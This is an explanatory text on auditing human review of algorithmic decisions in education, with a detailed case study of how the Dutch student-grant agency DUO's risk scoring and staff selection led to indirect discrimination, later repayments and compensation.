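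Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics*, from the British body that provides digital services to universities, recommends that a university normally ask for a student's consent to each intervention it proposes. The university should also make clear any circumstances, such as a safeguarding concern, in which the student cannot opt out. A student who agrees to a meeting has not thereby consented to the scoring that prompted it. Data protection law also lets students object to profiling in many cases, and the university must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

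A university could let students separately refuse messages based on a score or refuse to be scored at all. This would probably do little harm. If 5% of the 10,000 students in the example refused a score, and they were no more likely to leave than others, about 75 of the 500 would leave. The tool would have caught only about 20 of them, and an adviser could still notice the rest.

Students who keep the score should be able to see the facts behind it, who else can see it and how to report an error. Lecturers who mark their work do not need access. The university should delete the score once it is no longer needed, so that a bad first term does not influence how a new adviser sees the student two years later.

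## Measuring whether human review works

An institution can prove that somebody reviewed every case and still not know whether the reviews helped. To find out, it has to follow students from the software's output to the final decision and compare the results with what the software would have produced alone. In the Dutch checks on grants for students living away from home, staff added more inequality than the risk score did, so an audit of only the software would have missed most of the inequality.

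### Records for an audit

The audit needs a record for every student, including those whose cases nobody reviewed. The record should contain the original output, the software version, the reviewer's decision and reason, the time taken, the final result and the outcome of any appeal. Overwriting a recommendation when a tutor changes it destroys the evidence of the error. If a college records only overrides, it cannot calculate an override rate, because it does not know how many outputs its tutors accepted.

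An overall rate can hide a lot, so the college should calculate one for each direction. With invented figures, the maths placements might look like this:

| Recommendation | Students | Changed by tutors | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation class | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Standard class | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The next step is to compare groups. For example, of the 200 students with a foundation recommendation, tutors might move up 8 of the 80 with foreign certificates (10%) and 32 of the other 120 (27%). Tutors may trust foreign certificates less, or the software may have made fewer mistakes with those students. A second tutor could read 40 files from each group without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If this tutor would move up about a quarter of each group, the first explanation is more likely.

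Auditors need to know students' ethnic origin, even though reviewers do not. DUO sent lists of students to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which returned only group totals. An institution without such help can group students by the information in their files, as Holstege and colleagues did with DUO's data, and check which groups the software flags unusually often.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

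A very low override rate may mean that the software is good or that reviewers approve everything. A very high one may mean that reviewers are rescuing students from a bad tool or spoiling the results of a good one. These invented cases each involve 1,000 yes-or-no outputs:

| Software errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
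| 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| 200 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 188 |
| 300 | 270 | 30 | 30% | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | 270 | 30% | 290 |

A target such as "override at least 5%" would therefore be a mistake. It would push the reviewers in the first row to spoil correct outputs, and those in the second could meet it by changing outputs at random. A sudden change in the override rate is a better warning sign than the rate itself. If tutors overrode 5% of recommendations every week until an update and 15% afterwards, somebody should check the update.

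### Checking the overrides and the acceptances

To compare the reviewers with the software alone, an auditor needs to reread only the decisions that reviewers changed, because the rest are the same either way. Rereading the 48 changed maths placements takes 12 hours at 15 minutes per file. If 36 of the changes were right and 12 were wrong, the tutors reduced the number of wrong placements by 24.

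When tutors override few placements, the result may be due to luck. If they had changed only 12 placements, 9 rightly and 3 wrongly, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven if each change were equally likely to be right or wrong.

To estimate how many errors tutors missed, which the overrides don't show, the auditor can read a random 100 of the 952 accepted recommendations. This takes 25 hours. If 3 are wrong, the best estimate is that tutors missed about 29 errors, though the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 80.

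The college can also measure missed errors by adding files with known errors to the tutors' normal work. It can use old cases under invented names, so that no real student is waiting for the answer. Tutors should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. As in training, some of the test files should contain correct recommendations.

If five tutors together catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 65%, with a plausible range of 48% to 79%. That is precise enough to show the team misses many errors, but not to rank the tutors, who would have had only eight errors each. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Tutors will notice a blank grade more easily than a 5 that should be a 7, so a test full of blanks would overstate their catch rate.

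### How DUO chose whom to visit

DUO paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents, and checked whether they really did. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, describes four steps:

1. The software gave every student risk points for type of education, age and distance from their parents, and sorted the students into six categories.
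2. DUO staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided whether to order a home visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood, and sent DUO a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could impose a fine.

In 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had defended 376 students in such cases, 367 of whom had a migration background. DUO then commissioned the foundation Algorithm Audit to look for bias. The foundation could not measure differences by origin until Statistics Netherlands supplied the totals in May 2024. In the foundation's study, students have a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

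The most complete data concern the 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014:

| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
| --- | --- |
| All grant recipients | 22.0% |
| Labelled high risk by the software | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff | 63.2% |
| Found to be using the grant unlawfully | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO's decision during the year | 85.2% |

The comparison has to cover every stage, because the final stage, objections, looks fair on its own. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. But most of the students who had to object came from one group, and deciding their objections fairly could not correct that imbalance.

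### Rebuilding the selection rates

Algorithm Audit calculated that students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff. Among students with a high-risk label, they were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. This last figure is the most informative about the human step, because it compares students to whom the software gave the same label.

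The published counts roughly reproduce the ratio of 6.2. About 54,700 recipients (22.0%) had a non-European migration background. Staff selected 2,810 students, of whom about 1,776 (63.2%) came from this group, a selection rate of 3.2%. The other 1,034 came from the remaining 193,950 recipients, a rate of 0.53%. The first rate is 6.1 times the second. This differs slightly from 6.2 mainly because the calculation compares the group with all other students, including those with a European migration background.

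The published counts do not quite add up. By risk category, staff selected 2,400 high-risk students, 640 low-risk students and 140 whose risk was unknown. The sum is 3,180, which is 370 more than the published total of 2,810, and rounding to the nearest ten cannot explain the difference. Probably 370 of the visits could not take place. An earlier report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), gives a success rate of 38.9% for the 2014 checks, which matches the 1,240 cases of unlawful use as a share of 3,180 (39%) but not of 2,810 (44%). The choice of total hardly affects the comparison between groups, since the ratio is 6.2 with the larger total and 6.1 with the smaller.

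The counts also allow an estimate of how much the software contributed. If staff had selected students at the same rate regardless of background within each risk label (high, low or unknown), the overall ratio would have been about 1.7. The high-risk label combines two categories, and students with a non-European migration background made up 43.5% of the upper one. Even if staff had taken all their high-risk cases from the upper category, regardless of background, the ratio would have been only about 2.1. Most of the inequality therefore arose when staff selected students.

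DUO staff ordered no visit for 94% of the students labelled high risk, partly because DUO could make few visits. Treating that figure as an override rate could therefore overstate how independently the reviewers judged cases.

The 2019 figures give another reason not to audit only the software. That year, students with a non-European migration background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label (a ratio of 0.9). One reason is that the software put students in a separate "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, which was common among migrants from outside Europe. Staff still selected students with a non-European migration background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

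### Instructions that may explain the gap

Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials' prejudice caused the gap, and did not investigate what did. It cautions that the work instructions may be responsible. For example, staff did not send inspectors to student houses or care institutions. They also considered whether students were registered with relatives, how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area, and how far the address was from the parents' home.

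An instruction that never mentions origin can have this effect. In a made-up example, 700 of 1,000 high-risk students of Dutch origin live in student houses, compared with 200 of 1,000 high-risk students with a non-European migration background. If staff exclude student houses and select 10% of everyone else, they select 30 students from the first group and 80 from the second. Students in the second group are then 2.7 times as likely to get a visit, even though no official has treated two similar addresses differently.

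Distance from the parents' home probably counted twice, first in the risk score and again when people chose which students to visit. According to Algorithm Audit, students registered at no distance from their parents in 2014 had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a visit. The foundation thinks instructions to look for students living near their parents are the obvious explanation, and it recommends against using the same criterion at several stages.

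The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) describes training for inspectors and staff sessions on unconscious bias. These may improve how inspectors treat students, but they would not change the effect of excluding student houses. To find out whether an instruction causes a gap, an institution can apply the selection rules to old files with and without that instruction and compare the results.

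### Did one group misuse the grant more often?

Inspectors found unlawful use in 1,240 of the 2,810 home visits and lawful use in the other 1,570. Based on the published shares, they reported unlawful use in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European migration background and 17% of visits to others. A defender of the checks could argue that staff were right to concentrate on the first group.

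Staff did not choose students at random within either group, so the figures cannot establish this. In another invented example, two groups each have 10,000 students, 400 of whom misuse the grant. In group A, most of the 400 are registered with relatives. Staff look for such addresses, make 500 visits and find 300 cases, or 60%. In group B, 350 of the 400 are registered in student houses, which staff never visit. Staff make 50 visits elsewhere and find 8 cases, or 16%. The records then contain 300 cases from group A and 8 from group B, although misuse is equally common in both.

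Algorithm Audit compares this to looking at one group through a magnifying glass. It could not determine whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, or test whether the visits themselves were biased. However, innocent students with a non-European migration background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing unlawful.

Random checks can show whether human review works if there are enough of them. Like the Education Inspectorate's random visits to schools, they include cases that the algorithm would not have selected. Algorithm Audit used two samples of grant recipients drawn at random, rather than by the software and staff who normally made the selection. Of the 387 students in the 2014 sample, 3.6% had used the grant unlawfully, as had 3.8% of the 293 in the 2017 sample.

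The samples support part of the case for targeted checks, which in 2014 found misuse more than ten times as often as random ones. But 3.6% of all recipients would be about 9,000 students (plausible range 5,000 to 15,000), so the 1,240 cases DUO found were probably a small part of the total. The samples also contained too little evidence to justify using age or type of education as risk criteria. Only distance was consistently linked to misuse, and only in some distance categories.

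The samples were too small to compare students by origin. About 85 of the 387 students in 2014 would have had a non-European migration background, and at the average rate only three of them would have been misusing the grant. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 3% rate from a 6% rate, DUO would have needed about 750 students from each group, which would have taken about 3,400 random checks if the groups' shares were the same as in 2014. DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for visits between 2012 and 2023, so it would have had enough random checks if one visit in seven had been to a randomly chosen student.

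### From suspension to repayment

DUO had missed earlier chances to find the problem. It left this model out of a government-wide review of risk models because the review covered only direct use of data on origin, and the model contained no such data. About a year before the press reports, DUO told the minister that it might have a blind spot and proposed an outside investigation. According to DUO, it had not started one when the reports appeared.

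DUO stopped using the model on 21 June 2023 and later began random checks, exempting vulnerable students such as those in care institutions or crisis shelters. In March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that seemingly neutral criteria had disadvantaged some groups without good reason.

On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from a home visit because discrimination in the selection had made it unlawful. DUO had no other evidence against the student, so the court annulled the decision. According to Computable, the data protection authority said in findings published two weeks later that DUO had no objective justification for the criteria and had processed students' data unlawfully. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm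 was working.

The minister then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from these checks since 2012, affecting about 10,000 students. According to Ministerie van OCW, one reason was that manual selection had gone wrong as well as automated selection. The ministry set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration. DUO made the first repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

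### Compensation, and the objection to it

Repayment does not make up for the stress of an accusation or the debts that followed. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter of 2 April, accepts that the state is liable and sets out a compensation scheme:

| Former and current students | Offer |
| --- | --- |
| About 12,000 who had a visit but no penalty | €500 |
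| About 10,000 who had a visit and a penalty | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Up to 4,000 visited in trials of the method in 2009–12 | The same amounts, but they have to come forward |

DUO contacts the first two groups itself, so those students do not have to apply. Anyone who chooses an individual assessment gives up the standard offer and may receive less, so the ministry pays for independent legal advice. The scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration. It should finish in 2030, so a student whom DUO fined in 2012 could wait 18 years for a settlement.

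Some of the money will go to people who misused the grant. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, called it unjust to reward fraud and asked the government to make the offer only to those wrongly accused. The objection is understandable, but the government has no lawful way to tell the two groups apart, because it cannot use the evidence from the visits and nobody can now establish where a student slept in 2014. An individual assessment may still take a student's past conduct into account.

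### Whether to build a new risk model

DUO still selects students at random, but Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) describes a planned change to the checks, which will start with the least intrusive step. DUO first tells applicants that it may check their address. It then asks randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract, and considers stronger measures only if the document leaves doubt. In a trial, many students sent in the document and appreciated this kind of check. The ministry wants the new process to start during the 2026–27 academic year, after an outside review.

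The ministry is also preparing a new risk model, although it lacks enough clean data to validate one. It plans to analyse past checks in a secure test environment. DUO chose most of those checks using its old selection process, so a model trained on them could reproduce DUO's past suspicions. Random checks provide better data, but slowly, since 1,000 checks would find about 36 cases at a misuse rate of 3.6%.

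People disagree about whether DUO should have such a model at all. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, because filtering people by characteristics such as postcode or income can easily lead to unlawful discrimination (Cursor's *State Commission*). The argument for a model is that it could spare innocent students from checks, since at the 2014 success rates, finding 100 cases would take about 260 targeted checks or 2,800 random ones.

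That argument is strong when every check is a home visit, but much weaker when most checks only require a student to upload a contract. DUO should therefore find out how well random document checks work before it returns to profiling. If it builds a model, it should test the model and the staff who use it together on a new random sample, because the old success rate depended on both.

### When to retrain, restrict or stop

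Measurements protect students only if a bad result has consequences. An institution could adopt rules like these, with its own figures:

| Measurement | Limit | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer than 24 of 40 | Retrain them and test again within a month |
| Blind rereading of overrides | Fewer than half were right | Require a second opinion before any override |
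| Blind rereading of accepted outputs | More than 6 of 100 were wrong | Have people decide that type of case without the software |
| Selection rates for groups with the same output | One group's rate is over 1.5 times another's | Suspend selection until somebody finds the cause |
| Random checks | They find as many cases as targeted ones | Shut the algorithm down |

The limit on selection rates should apply only above a minimum number of cases. If staff select four people from one group and two from another of the same size, the ratio is 2.0, but the difference could easily be due to chance. DUO's 2014 numbers were large enough to avoid this problem. Staff selected about 1,770 high-risk students with a non-European migration background and 630 others, although the first group was much smaller.

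A gap can have a good explanation, such as a real difference in the evidence. The institution should have to give that explanation before it resumes selection, and someone outside the team that runs the checks should judge it. Otherwise the people who wrote the instructions would decide whether the instructions were at fault.

Each rule should also cover students whose cases are already closed. The simplest rule is to reopen every decision made since the last audit that found no problem, so more frequent audits leave fewer cases to reopen. DUO selected about 2,200 students a year. A yearly comparison by origin, with the power to stop the checks, could have left roughly that many cases to reopen instead of nearly 25,000.
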